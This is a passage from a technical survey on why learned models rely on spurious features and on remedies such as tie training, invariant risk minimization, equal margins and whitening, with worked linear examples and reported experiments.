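Annotators may also misjudge which responses are equally good. The same reader imagined a designer who can't observe whether a response is good, only how good it looks. In this example, quick judgments correlate with actual quality at 0.8 and careful ones at 0.95. The designer labels the training choices by quick judgment and selects ties by careful judgment. The authors agreed that tie training can't improve on the careful judgment here, though it can reduce the weight on anything that affects only the quick one. They present tie training as a remedy for goal misgeneralization,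 and it doesn't correct a misspecified reward.

Training on ties pulls a model toward the judge's own weighting, including the judge's bias. Suppose a linear judge gives length one tenth of the weight it gives quality. Two responses then look tied when one is longer by 1 unit and worse by 0.1. Random labels for this pair pull the model toward scoring both responses equally, which requires its weight on length to be one tenth of its weight on quality too. Tie training still helps if the model's relative weight on length was originally larger than that.

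### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties have much more effect than others. *Selective Tie Learning*, an October 2026 follow-up by Moya and colleagues, calculates how much a single tie reduces spurious reliance in a log-linear model that DPO has already trained on strict choices. It measures reliance by E, the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the score difference. For a small added weight on one tie, the predicted reduction in E is proportional to

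(β/2N) × tanh(z/2) × (∇E·K⁻¹d),

where N is the number of strict choices, z is the model's margin on the tie, and d is the difference in spurious features. The matrix K measures how strongly the strict choices resist a change in the spurious weights, after the intended weights have readjusted.

The tanh factor determines how strongly a tie changes the weights. If the model already scores both responses equally, z is zero and the tie has no effect. The last factor gives the direction of the change, which can make a tie harmful. Suppose β = 1, the model has a weight of 1 on both length and emojis, and these features are uncorrelated with equal variances. Emojis are almost collinear with an intended feature, so the strict choices constrain the emoji weight only a tenth as strongly as the length weight. If one response in a tie has 2 more units of length and 1 fewer unit of emojis, the margin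 is 1. Training on this tie shrinks the margin mainly by raising the emoji weight, which rises five times as much as the length weight falls, so total spurious reliance increases.

For small added weights, the effects of separate ties add up, so the best set of a given size consists of the ties with the largest predicted reductions. With larger weights, two similar ties have partly overlapping effects, because training on one shrinks the margin of the other.

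Calculating these predictions requires K and a measure of spurious reliance, both of which take a lot of computation to estimate for a neural network. A rule that takes less computation is to pick the ties with the largest absolute margins, which requires only running the trained model and the reference on each response. Moya and colleagues prove that this rule gives the largest expected reduction among rules that use only margins, if the spurious differences in the ties are Gaussian with the same covariance as in the strict data, up to scale. The expected reduction is then proportional to z·tanh(z/2), where z is the margin, so a tie with a margin of 2 gives about 12 times the expected reduction of one with a margin of 0.5.

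When Moya and colleagues added ties one at a time to a linear model, the predicted reductions had a relative error of 4.2% and the right sign 99.8% of the time. They then compared the margin rule with random selection, measuring accuracy with the spurious correlations reversed:

- In the linear model, 100 ties chosen by margin did as well as about 300 random ones.
- In a small neural network, 500 ties chosen by margin beat 500 random ones by about 7.5 points and also beat 1,500 random ones.
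- On a new version of the hotel task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by margin and 74.6% with 500 random ones.
- In a task where the safer of two responses always won and usually contained more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

The margin rule did about as well as the predictions that required more compute in the first three settings and better in the emoji task. Its advantage narrowed as the selected set approached the full pool of ties.

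Moya and colleagues built every pool by taking a winning response and changing only its spurious features, for example by deleting its emojis. This requires the designer to know which features are spurious. The designer wouldn't need to know this if the pool used pairs that annotators judge equally good, but the paper leaves open how to build a reliable pool from natural preference data.

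## Ways to remove the ambiguity or change the choice

A designer can add training data that rules out some of the weightings that fit the existing data, or change the training rule so that it selects a different one of them. Added data can rule out the unintended weightings whichever feature the score is meant to depend on, but a new rule helps only if it happens to favor that feature.

### Examples that break the correlation

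In the example with the clock, every solution has the form (c, 10 − c, −1). Suppose the designer adds one level in which the agent picks up a coin away from the wall after 4 minutes, and the correct reward is 6. The new equation is c − 4 = 6, so c is 10 and the right end gets no weight. In general, adding an example with a numerical target removes exactly one dimension of the null space if some null vector changes the example's score, and none otherwise.

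One extra dimension of training data may be enough, depending on which features the new example separates. Suppose the game records the coin, the wall, the agent's position and the stopped screen as four features that are all 1 on a completed level, with a target of 1. Gradient descent from zero gives each a weight of ¼. Adding a level with a coin and none of the other three features, (1, 0, 0, 0), fixes the coin's weight at 1. The other three weights must then sum to zero, and gradient descent from zero sets each of them to zero. If the new level instead lacks only the wall, (1, 0, 1, 1), the wall's weight becomes 0, but the coin and the two remaining spurious features each get ⅓.

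A label is weaker evidence because labeling the moved coin a success only narrows the weights to the cone w_coin > |w_end|. A tie would give the missing equation, w_end = 0.

Adding new labeled examples may also fail to change a maximum-margin classifier. In the earlier example with majority points at (1, 2) and minority points at (9, −2), the classifier was (0.2, 0.4). Adding an exception at (20, −2) doesn't change it, because that point already has a margin of 3.2. Adding an exception as hard as the majority points, at (1, −2), changes the classifier to (1, 0). Designers who can collect only labels should therefore look for hard exceptions. If the training target were instead the numerical value of the intended feature, the easy exception at (20, −2) would be enough to recover that feature.

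### Training on several environments

Sometimes nobody can produce crossed examples, but the data come from several environments where the spurious correlation differs in strength. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed using those differences to find the intended features. In their main example, the target is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is the target plus separate noise of variance 1. Both x₁ and the noise in the target have variance s, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

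Least squares gives the weights 1/(s + 1) on x₁ and s/(s + 1) on x₂. These are (0.09, 0.91) in the first environment and (0.05, 0.95) in the second, so a model trained in the ordinary way on the combined data relies mostly on x₂. The model fails if something else sets x₂ at test time. Minimizing the error in the worst environment doesn't help, because Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the environments' errors, and minimizing any such average puts more weight on x₂ than on x₁.

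Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the data on which the same weights are optimal in every environment. A regression on x₁ alone meets this condition because its weight is 1 in both environments, but a regression on x₂ alone doesn't, since its weight is 0.95 in one and 0.98 in the other.

For a linear score, weights w are invariant if and only if w·∇R(w) = 0 in each environment, where R is that environment's loss. This means that multiplying all the weights by a factor slightly above or below 1 must not reduce the loss in any environment. IRMv1, the practical version of the method, adds the square of w·∇R(w) for each environment to the training loss.

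In the example, the condition works out to

s(w₁² + 2w₁w₂ + 2w₂² − w₁ − 2w₂) + w₂² = 0.

With one environment, the weights that satisfy the condition form an ellipse. If the condition holds for two different values of s, the bracketed term and w₂² must both be zero, which leaves only (1, 0) and (0, 0). The weights (0, 0) give a prediction of zero for every input and have twice the error of (1, 0), so training yields (1, 0).

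### How many environments are enough

Two environments were enough because there was one spurious feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study linear classification with Gaussian features and unlimited data. They prove that IRM finds the best classifier that uses only the intended features if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, IRM relies on spurious features, and a classifier that uses only those can have a lower training loss than the intended one.

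This is because a combination of spurious features can look stable. Suppose there are two environments and two spurious features with equal noise. The features average 1 and 0.5 times the label in the first environment, and 0.5 and 1 times the label in the second. Their sum averages 1.5 times the label in both, so it passes the invariance test. If we add a third environment where each feature averages 1 times the label, the sum averages 2 times the label there, and no combination of the two features passes. Each environment adds roughly one equation that a passing combination must satisfy, much as each crossed example did.

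*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proves that a related rule also eliminates every spurious feature when there are more environments than spurious features. The proof does not assume binary labels or Gaussian noise. Having enough environments would be difficult for complex data, which Rosenfeld and colleagues expect to have far more spurious dimensions than environments.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRMv1 can also miss the intended invariance on very simple problems, even with unlimited data, and then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. Finite samples aggravate this failure.

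*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) presents small linear problems for testing such methods. In one, five intended features separate the classes by a small margin, with averages of +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. Five spurious features have averages that are typically about ten times as large but change between environments. A learner has to accept a few training errors to prefer the intended features. With three environments, IRMv1 misclassified 48–49% of test examples, hardly better than guessing. It came close to the best possible result with about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features.

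### When invariance alone fails

More environments don't always help. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) considers the four-point data, with the spurious feature agreeing with the label at a different rate in each environment. Every weighting with w₁ > |w₂| makes no errors in any environment, so all these weightings are optimal everywhere and satisfy the invariance condition, even with infinitely many environments. In the regression example, the intended feature left some error that x₂ could reduce by a different amount in each environment, and this variation revealed that x₂ was spurious.

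Ahuja and colleagues add an information constraint, which selects the predictor with the lowest-entropy output among those that predict well. On the four points, a representation that keeps both features has four possible values, while one that keeps only the intended feature has two and still determines every label. In practice they penalize the variance of the score, which is easier to compute than entropy.

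The penalty also keeps gradient descent from converging slowly on these points. With 90% agreement and one choice of penalty, the ratio of spurious to intended weight provably falls below 0.001 by a time when the ratio under ordinary training is still at least 0.09.

The information constraint can also favor the wrong feature. When the label is a noisy combination of two intended features, a single spurious feature can have both lower entropy and lower error than that combination. In that case, the invariance constraint excludes the spurious feature. Ahuja and colleagues tried both constraints on the unit tests, one of which imitates the cows-and-camels problem, with intended features a hundredth the size of the background features. The table gives average test errors.

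| Test | Environments | Ordinary training | Information constraint | IRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels | 3 | 42% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Cows and camels | 6 | 37% | 2% | 46% | 43% |
| Small margin | 3 | 48% | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| Small margin | 6 | 33% | 26% | 14% | 19% |

The information constraint solves the first test, where the intended features are fully predictive, and IRM does best on the second once there are enough environments. Combining them should in theory work in both cases, but the combination failed on cows and camels with six environments. Ahuja and colleagues attribute similar failures on photographs to tuning. A designer may therefore still need to know whether the intended features are fully predictive.

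If a gap separates the classes along the intended features, many boundaries fit inside it. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error if test examples may fall anywhere in that gap, because a different boundary could have produced the same training data. Their positive results for classification assume that the intended features take no new values at test time.

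### Two stages and fresh examples

Wald and colleagues study a setting in which every rule that separates the training data with a given margin fails to be invariant. They avoid this by splitting the data from each of the two environments in half. In the first stage, they compute a weight vector for each environment by multiplying each example in the first half by its label and averaging the results. Apart from noise, the two vectors are μ_c + θ₁μ_s and μ_c + θ₂μ_s, where μ_c is the intended direction, μ_s is the spurious direction, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the strengths of the correlation in each environment.

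The second stage uses the other half of the data to choose just two numbers, v₁ and v₂, by which to multiply these vectors before adding them. The sum is

(v₁ + v₂)μ_c + (v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂)μ_s.

The method maximizes the average margin while requiring positive examples to have the same average score in both environments. Since the environments differ only in θ, this requires v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0, which cancels the spurious direction. For example, if θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.5, the solution is v₁ = −0.5 and v₂ = 1, which leaves half of μ_c.

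The fresh examples are essential because each example in the first half adds its own noise to the weights, which raises that example's score. Memorization would therefore distort the comparison between environments. In the second half, two numbers are too few to memorize anything.

The environments also have to differ enough. With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.9, only a tenth of μ_c is left after the cancellation, while the noise from both averages remains. The simplest form of the guarantee assumes a difference of more than 0.1 between θ₁ and θ₂, enough examples, and strong enough signals.

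In simulations, the two-stage method kept its worst-case accuracy high as the number of coordinates grew. Wald and colleagues also tested a version on the bird photographs, aiming for the same rate of missed positives on land and water backgrounds. In ordinary training, penalizing the difference between the two rates stopped working once the model had enough features to fit every example. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, however many features there were.

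### Questions about undetermined features

A designer who can question people can ask about the weights that the data leave open. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, do this for robots that learn a linear reward from demonstrations. A person who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. The demonstrations then provide plenty of evidence about the weight on distance to the laptop, but only unreliable evidence about the weight on distance to people.

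The method first sorts the features into those the demonstrations cover well, those the person neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It finds the neglected features by checking how the features vary across the demonstrations, and uses a language model to identify the irrelevant ones. The robot then builds a prior over the weights that keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-covered features, treats all weights on the neglected features as equally plausible, and holds the weights on the irrelevant features near zero.

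Next, the robot asks a person to choose between two possible movements. It picks the pair whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Because most of the uncertainty in the prior is about the neglected features, the robot tends to pick movements that differ in those features.

In simulations with two tasks and ten demonstrations, this prior gave 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The standard method starts from all the evidence in the demonstrations. Correcting only the irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement, so much of the gain came from discarding the misleading evidence about the neglected features.

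The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 people, the new prior and this explanation each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more. But in simulations with one neglected feature, rewards learned with explanations peaked after a few questions and then got worse. Answers based only on distance to a person don't show how to trade that distance off against the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns.

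The method depends on sorting the features correctly. If it misclassifies a well-covered feature as neglected, the robot discards good evidence and has to ask for it again. This problem did not arise in the user study because the robot was given the correct groups. The language model's list of irrelevant features also amounts to a judgment about which features are spurious, and the demonstrations alone could not supply that judgment.

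### Equal margins

The remaining remedies change which classifier the learner chooses without changing the data. A maximum-margin classifier requires every margin to be at least 1 but allows some to be much larger than others. Puli and colleagues propose making all the margins equal. They prove that in their data model, with fewer features than examples, any linear classifier that gives every training example the same margin uses only the intended feature.

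In the proof, requiring every example to have margin b gives one linear equation per example. A weight of b on the intended feature solves them all. This solution is almost certainly unique if there are more examples than features and the sample contains both majority examples and exceptions. For the same reason, least squares on the ±1 labels finds the intended weights.

Puli and colleagues also design four losses for models that can't solve such equations directly. Two add a penalty on large scores to the logistic loss, either λ·score² or λ·log(1 + score²). A third follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin and then rises as its mirror image. The fourth multiplies the margin m by 1 − σ(m/T) before taking the logistic loss, which makes the loss lowest at a margin of about 1.28T. The fourth loss gave nearly perfect accuracy in their linear simulation with 300 features, where ordinary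 training got fewer than 40% of the test examples right.

They also trained neural networks with these losses. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the range across the four losses. For the columns headed "tuned with groups", they chose the training settings using a validation set with known groups. For the other two, they used only the class labels.

| Task | Ordinary, tuned with groups | Equal margins, tuned with groups | Ordinary, tuned without | Equal margins, tuned without |
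|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair or not | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Land birds or water birds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| Toxic comments or not | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every loss beat ordinary training on every task, though each figure averages only two runs. Changing the step size and weight penalty also moved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on the hair task by more than 20 points.

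The theorem assumes that the intended feature has the same size in every example. When its size varies, equal margins are the wrong goal. In the example with points at (1, 2) and (9, −2), the maximum-margin weights give both points a margin of 1, so a rule that equalizes margins would choose the same spurious weights. Equal margins can prevent a classifier from memorizing exceptions with noise features, but they don't correct a geometric skew that comes from harder majority examples.

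### Whitening

Holstege and colleagues reach nearly the same rule by whitening the data, which equalizes the variance in every direction. Standardizing each feature separately doesn't do this, because it leaves them correlated.

In Puli and colleagues' data model, a maximum-margin classifier trained after whitening puts all its weight on the intended feature when there are fewer features than examples. Among the weights w on the original features that give every example a margin of at least 1, this classifier has the smallest wᵀSw, where S is the covariance matrix of the centered data. Up to a constant factor, wᵀSw is the average of (w·x)², which is the squared margin because the label is ±1. The classifier therefore minimizes the average squared margin and makes all the margins equal to 1 if it can.

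Holstege and colleagues show that the penalty on squared scores used by Puli and colleagues is equivalent to an ordinary weight penalty on whitened data. When the scores average zero, it also equals the variance penalty of Ahuja and colleagues. In a linear model, these methods therefore favor the same kind of solution, although they were developed from different starting points.

Holstege and colleagues' main theorem covers the case with more noise features than examples. The intended feature is the label plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The spurious feature is γ times a second ±1 value plus noise of the same variance. That value has correlation ρ with the label. As the numbers of examples and noise features grow in a fixed ratio, the weights after whitening tend to

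intended weight = (ζ − ρ²)/(ζ² − ρ²) and γ × spurious weight = ρσ²/(ζ² − ρ²), where ζ = 1 + σ².

Multiplying the spurious weight by γ puts both weights on the same scale, and the result does not depend on γ, so enlarging the spurious feature no longer increases its influence. The proof shows that least squares would give the two features these weights with unlimited data.

With noise of standard deviation 0.1, they depend on the correlation as follows.

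| Spurious value agrees with label | ρ | Intended contribution | Spurious contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Limit of 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At 90% agreement, whitening nearly eliminates the spurious feature. As agreement approaches 100%, the two features become equally good measures of the label, and their contributions become equal. Changing the model's preference can't replace the information that exceptions would have given. If there are no exceptions and no noise, and the spurious feature is three times as large as the other, the data vary in only one direction, so whitening changes nothing and the spurious feature still contributes 90% of the score.

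Whitening can also amplify noise. According to the theorem, the noise features add a random error to the score of a new example, with a variance proportional to 1/(ψ − 1), where ψ is the number of noise features per example. At 90% agreement, the standard deviation of this error is about 0.2 if ψ = 1.2, but if ψ = 1.01 it is about 1, as large as the score. This happens because some directions hardly vary when the numbers of features and examples are close, and whitening inflates them. Holstege and colleagues reduce the problem by adjusting the estimated variances before whitening.

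Holstege and colleagues tested whitening by training linear classifiers on the internal features of neural networks. On the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 13.5 points higher with whitening than with no rescaling, and 23.6 points higher than with standardizing. Whitening also helped on the hair task, but made no clear difference for sentence pairs, where the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. They suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that classifiers may need it to judge some pairs. Whitening relies on the misleading features varying most. If the intended feature varies most, removing the preference for high variance can do harm.

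### Robustness to attack can increase the reliance

Adversarial training trains a model on inputs that an attacker has changed, within a fixed budget, to maximize the loss. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that this can increase reliance on spurious features in linear regression, even when the target depends only on the intended ones.

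For Gaussian data, they prove that the adversarial loss equals

E + 2√(2/π)·ε‖w‖·√E + ε²‖w‖²,

where E is the ordinary mean squared error and ε is the attacker's budget. The attack therefore acts as a penalty on the weights. How the budget limits the attacker determines which measure of length ‖w‖ is:

- If it limits the Euclidean length of the change, ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights, and the last term is a ridge penalty.
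- If it limits the sum of the changes across features, ‖w‖ is the largest absolute weight.
- If it limits the change to each feature separately, ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute weights.

The first two penalties favor spreading weight over correlated features, so a larger attack budget increased reliance on spurious features in Moayeri and colleagues' simulations. They explain that an attacker must divide its budget when the model uses several sources of evidence. Under the third kind of attack, a spurious feature received weight only if it was larger than the intended ones, because the attacker then needed a bigger change to disrupt it. This matches the earlier result that minimizing the sum of absolute weights favors the larger of two collinear features.

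When Moayeri and colleagues disrupted the spurious correlations, models trained on all the features were consistently more vulnerable than models trained on only the intended features. Robustness to small deliberate changes in the input is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the intended weights.

### What each remedy has to know

Each remedy that can reduce spurious weight needs some information or assumption that the original training examples don't provide.

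| Remedy | What the designer must supply or assume |
|---|---|
| Crossed examples with numerical targets | Correct targets for situations in which the features come apart |
| Crossed examples with labels | Exceptions as hard to classify as the majority examples |
| Ties | Pairs of equally good options that differ in spurious features |
| Invariant risk minimization | The environment of each example, and more environments than spurious features |
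| Information constraint | Intended features that are fully predictive and take no new values at test time |
| Two-stage method | The environment of each example, a correlation that differs between environments, and fresh examples for the second stage |
| Targeted questions | A list of candidate features, a judgment of which ones the demonstrations neglected and which are irrelevant, and a person to answer |
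| Equal margins | A fully predictive intended feature of about the same size in every example, and some exceptions in the data |
| Whitening | Misleading features that vary more than the intended ones, and enough exceptions in the data |

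## How far the linear results hold in neural networks

A linear learner is given features at a fixed scale, and training changes only their weights. A neural network computes its own features from the raw input, so training also changes how it computes them, and therefore how large each one is when it enters the final score.

Even a small step toward a neural network changes how training divides weight between the features. Suppose each weight in the toy example is the square of a trained number, so the score is u₁²·x₁ + u₂²·x₂. The features are collinear, and the spurious one is 10% larger. With ordinary weights, least-squares training from zero gives the spurious feature 55% of the score. With squared weights that both start at one millionth, its share is 79%. The gradient for each u is proportional to u, so larger weights grow faster and a small early lead compounds. The layers of a network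 multiply trained numbers together in a similar way.

The linear results should hold best for linear probes, because a probe is trained on a network whose weights stay fixed. They should be less reliable for fine-tuning, which changes the whole network.

### Thirty-seven features in competition

A study from August 2026 examined which of two text features a classifier learns when they coincide perfectly in training. In one comparison, every passage in the first class was computer code in Spanish and every passage in the second was English prose. The researchers then tested the classifier on English code and Spanish prose, where the two features predict different labels.

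The researchers used 37 features, including language, emotional tone, lying and the presence of a particular emoji, which gave 663 workable pairs. Using the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, they trained on each pair once with the correlation in each direction, for 1,326 contests in all. They either fine-tuned all of the model's weights or trained a linear probe on its activations averaged over the passage.

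They scored each contest by the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels, averaged over the two kinds of test passage. They then gave each feature a strength, as in chess ratings, so that the difference between two features' strengths matched their contest's score as closely as possible. When they predicted each pair's winner from strengths fitted to the other pairs, they were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The training data favor neither feature in these contests, so this regularity must come from the model and the training method.

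For probes, the linear model explains the result. Let d_A be the difference that feature A makes to the average activations, and d_B the difference that B makes. If the two effects simply add up, the training classes differ by d_A + d_B, and a probe with a strong weight penalty points roughly in that direction. For a test passage in which the features conflict, the score is proportional to

(d_A + d_B)·(d_A − d_B) = ‖d_A‖² − ‖d_B‖².

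The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the activations more. This is the a² rule from least-squares training, where the score after a flip was (1 − a²)/(1 + a²). The measured strengths agreed well with this rule, even for unusual features such as a random string of characters or text in capitals.

The size of activation differences was a poorer guide to fine-tuning. Differences averaged over the passage had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the fine-tuning strengths, compared with 0.85 for differences measured at the last position, where the model is about to answer. Short markers inserted into the text, such as a fixed opening sentence, were often much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the activations suggested. Scale still matters in a fine-tuned network, but it is harder to know in advance which measure of scale to use.

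Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest features. If all the flattered users in a sycophancy detector's training data were looking for validation, the detector may learn to recognize such users and miss flattery of anyone else. In the larger model Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning relied more on all of these safety features, especially harmfulness.

The ranking was similar in other models, with rank correlations of 0.98–0.99 for probes and 0.82–0.92 for fine-tuning. In an earlier round with 21 features, reward models followed the same ranking as the classifiers. DPO and supervised fine-tuning also produced the same winners when the strengths differed widely.

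### Where fine-tuning departs from the linear model

The formula for probes also predicts that reversing the correlation won't change which feature determines the probe's output when the two conflict. If training pairs A's first value with B's second, the probe points along d_A − d_B. Its score on a conflicting passage is proportional to (d_A − d_B)·(d_A + d_B), the same as before.

Probes almost always behaved this way, but fine-tuning had notable exceptions. The fine-tuned model learned mood when one class was confident and happy and the other hedged and sad, but it learned confidence when the moods were swapped. Reversing the pairing also changed which feature the model learned for sycophancy and hedging, and for sycophancy and parenthetical asides. The researchers looked for a rule to predict these reversals but didn't find one.

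Naming the intended feature in the prompt also affected the two methods differently. An instruction to classify by one feature and ignore everything else moved the fine-tuned model toward that feature in a large majority of cases. It barely moved the probes, although the instruction came before the passage in the model's input. With the 27-billion-parameter model, naming the feature worked even for lying. The toy learner has no counterpart to this remedy because its two numbers don't encode what "coin" means, whereas a pretrained language model already has some representation of what lying is.

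In a linear model, recording a feature in smaller units increases its influence. Another experiment tried a similar change in neural networks by making the losing feature more blatant, for example by turning every sentence of a lying passage into an absurd falsehood. This moved the probes' log-odds by only 0.22 on average and reversed one contest out of 663. With fine-tuning, the log-odds moved by about 3.7, enough to reverse 58% of the near-ties but not the clear wins.

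Crossed examples helped less than the linear theory predicts. Suppose training covers three of the four combinations of an intended feature of ±1 and a spurious feature of ±B. The maximum-margin classifier is then (1, 0) for any B, so it also classifies the fourth combination correctly. In the study, adding a third combination moved nearly every classifier toward the intended feature, but classifiers got the fourth right for only 69% of feature pairs. They failed systematically when the spurious feature was stronger by more than about 12.7, and most of the failures involved safety features such as lying. When the researchers added scattered counterexamples instead, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the data. That fits the linear account of memorization, in which the difficulty of memorizing exceptions depends on how many there are.

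Chance also matters more in neural networks. A linear learner reaches a predictable solution from a given starting point and dataset. When two features had similar strengths, fine-tuning a network again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on, and about 40% of these runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar dependence on chance. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze where earlier agents had chosen a yellow gem over a red line, and concluded that the agents detect the goal object through one color channel of the image. The choice of channel is arbitrary, and changing only the random seed can change an agent's preference. An apparent preference for color over shape may therefore be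 of little use in predicting what the next training run will produce.

The feature-strength study reports that at least one of its conclusions is more likely than not wrong, but gives about 80% confidence in its overall account. AI tools ran most of the experiments, and the team did not review the code in detail. The biggest concern the study reports is the passages, which one language model wrote and another checked, while a person only spot-checked them. The single ranking also held only partly when six features coincided instead of two.

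### Predictive features and available ones

The features in those contests were equally predictive of the training labels. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) studied features that differ in predictivity (how often they indicate the right label) and availability (how easily a model can extract them from the input). The researchers made a feature more available by enlarging it, or made the competing feature less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers.

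The researchers used a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so no more often. They measured how much more a trained model relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier did. Linear models showed little excess reliance. Networks with even one hidden layer of nonlinear units showed more, and when the shortcut was large enough, they relied on it more than on the more predictive core feature. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature and right 85% of the time, the excess grew as the researchers added layers.

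This is consistent with the earlier result that linear learners favor larger features, because the data are different. Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 examples in which the two features often disagreed, so the data determined the best linear weights. Scale decides which feature a linear learner favors only when the data leave the best weights undetermined or when training stops early. A nonlinear network can overuse the larger feature even when the data determine the best linear weights, which the linear theory doesn't predict.

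Hermann and colleagues also prove a theorem about very wide networks with one hidden layer, in the limit where the examples of each class cluster tightly around a center. They show that linear networks have no bias toward available features, whereas networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, do. They measure bias by how much the shape of the fitted function changes when a feature is rescaled. A linear network's function has only one component in this limit, so rescaling changes its overall size but not its shape, and the measured bias is always zero. However, each feature's contribution to that function at the class center is proportional to (aμ)², where a is the feature's size and μ is the distance of its class average from zero before scaling. If two features have equal μ and one is three times as large, the larger one still supplies 90% of the score, so the theorem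 is compatible with the a² rule.

For ReLU networks, the measure favors the feature with the larger aμ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. The measure should therefore favor the less predictive feature once it is about 1.24 times as large as the other. This threshold is rough because the proof replaces the ReLU formula with a quadratic approximation and assumes little noise.

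The effect of size also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label. The network relied on the circle more as it got larger, and at four times the relative size it favored the circle even when the square was more predictive. In photographs of birds, enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's color all improved accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat. A designer who knows which feature is spurious can therefore weaken it in the input, much like shrinking a feature in a linear model.

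### When the intended feature is harder to compute

In the linear examples, the intended feature is a coordinate of the input, so its weight can start growing at the first step. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a task in which the network has to construct the intended feature. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, and no weighted sum of the two computes it. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples.

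LaBonte and Muthukumar train a two-layer ReLU network with logistic loss, using new random examples at every step. Without the spurious feature, such a network learns XOR in a number of steps proportional to log d. They prove that when the feature is present and λ is much smaller than 1/log d, the network still relies on the feature after about that many steps. At that point, its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as d grows.

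At first, the weights for both features grow in proportion to their current size. But the spurious weights also get a constant push, which is larger than the corresponding push on the XOR weights by a factor of about √d. The spurious weights soon dominate and give the majority examples large margins. The loss on those examples becomes nearly flat, so the XOR weights almost stop growing, and the minority examples are too rare to make up for it. This is gradient starvation, but the result is more severe than on the four-point data, where a single step with B = 1 was enough to classify the minority correctly. In the XOR task, the minority stays misclassified for the whole period the theorem covers.

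If λ stays constant as d grows, the network may eventually recover. In an idealized calculation for one neuron, the spurious margin levels off at log((1 − λ)/λ), much like the spurious weight on the four points. The XOR weights then grow exponentially at the rate

2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ),

which is 0.40 for λ = 0.1 and 0.09 for λ = 0.01. Making the exceptions ten times rarer therefore slows the recovery by a factor of about four. In simulations with a large enough λ, some neurons learned XOR while others kept the spurious feature. The network had not unlearned the shortcut, so a later change to its last layer could bring it back.

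The bias toward simple features also depends on the type of network. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses parity features, which extend XOR to more than two inputs. Transformers, the networks used in most language models, were more biased toward simple features than plain multilayer networks. This bias also made them less prone to overfitting and better at learning from noisy data.

### When more data helps

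More examples of the same kind help a linear learner when the features sometimes disagree, but they never resolve exact collinearity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) arrive at a similar distinction for networks in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They model training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its predictions on N examples.

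Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and wastes 0.2 bits per label, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes none. The shortcut gives the shorter total description up to 4,500 examples, and the intended rule does after that. If the shortcut fits the training distribution perfectly, it wastes no bits either, so its total description stays shorter however much data is added. The linear prediction therefore holds for perfect correlations.

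More data can also lead a network away from the intended rule. A complicated rule that identifies an example's environment and then uses the correlations specific to it may predict the training labels better than the intended features do. Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with added colors and watermarks. Learning the watermarks meant memorizing a bank of arbitrary patterns, which is worthwhile only with enough data. When they varied the amount of data, the networks switched between features as the compression account predicts. When the wrong feature is this complex, a smaller dataset can keep a network from relying on it.

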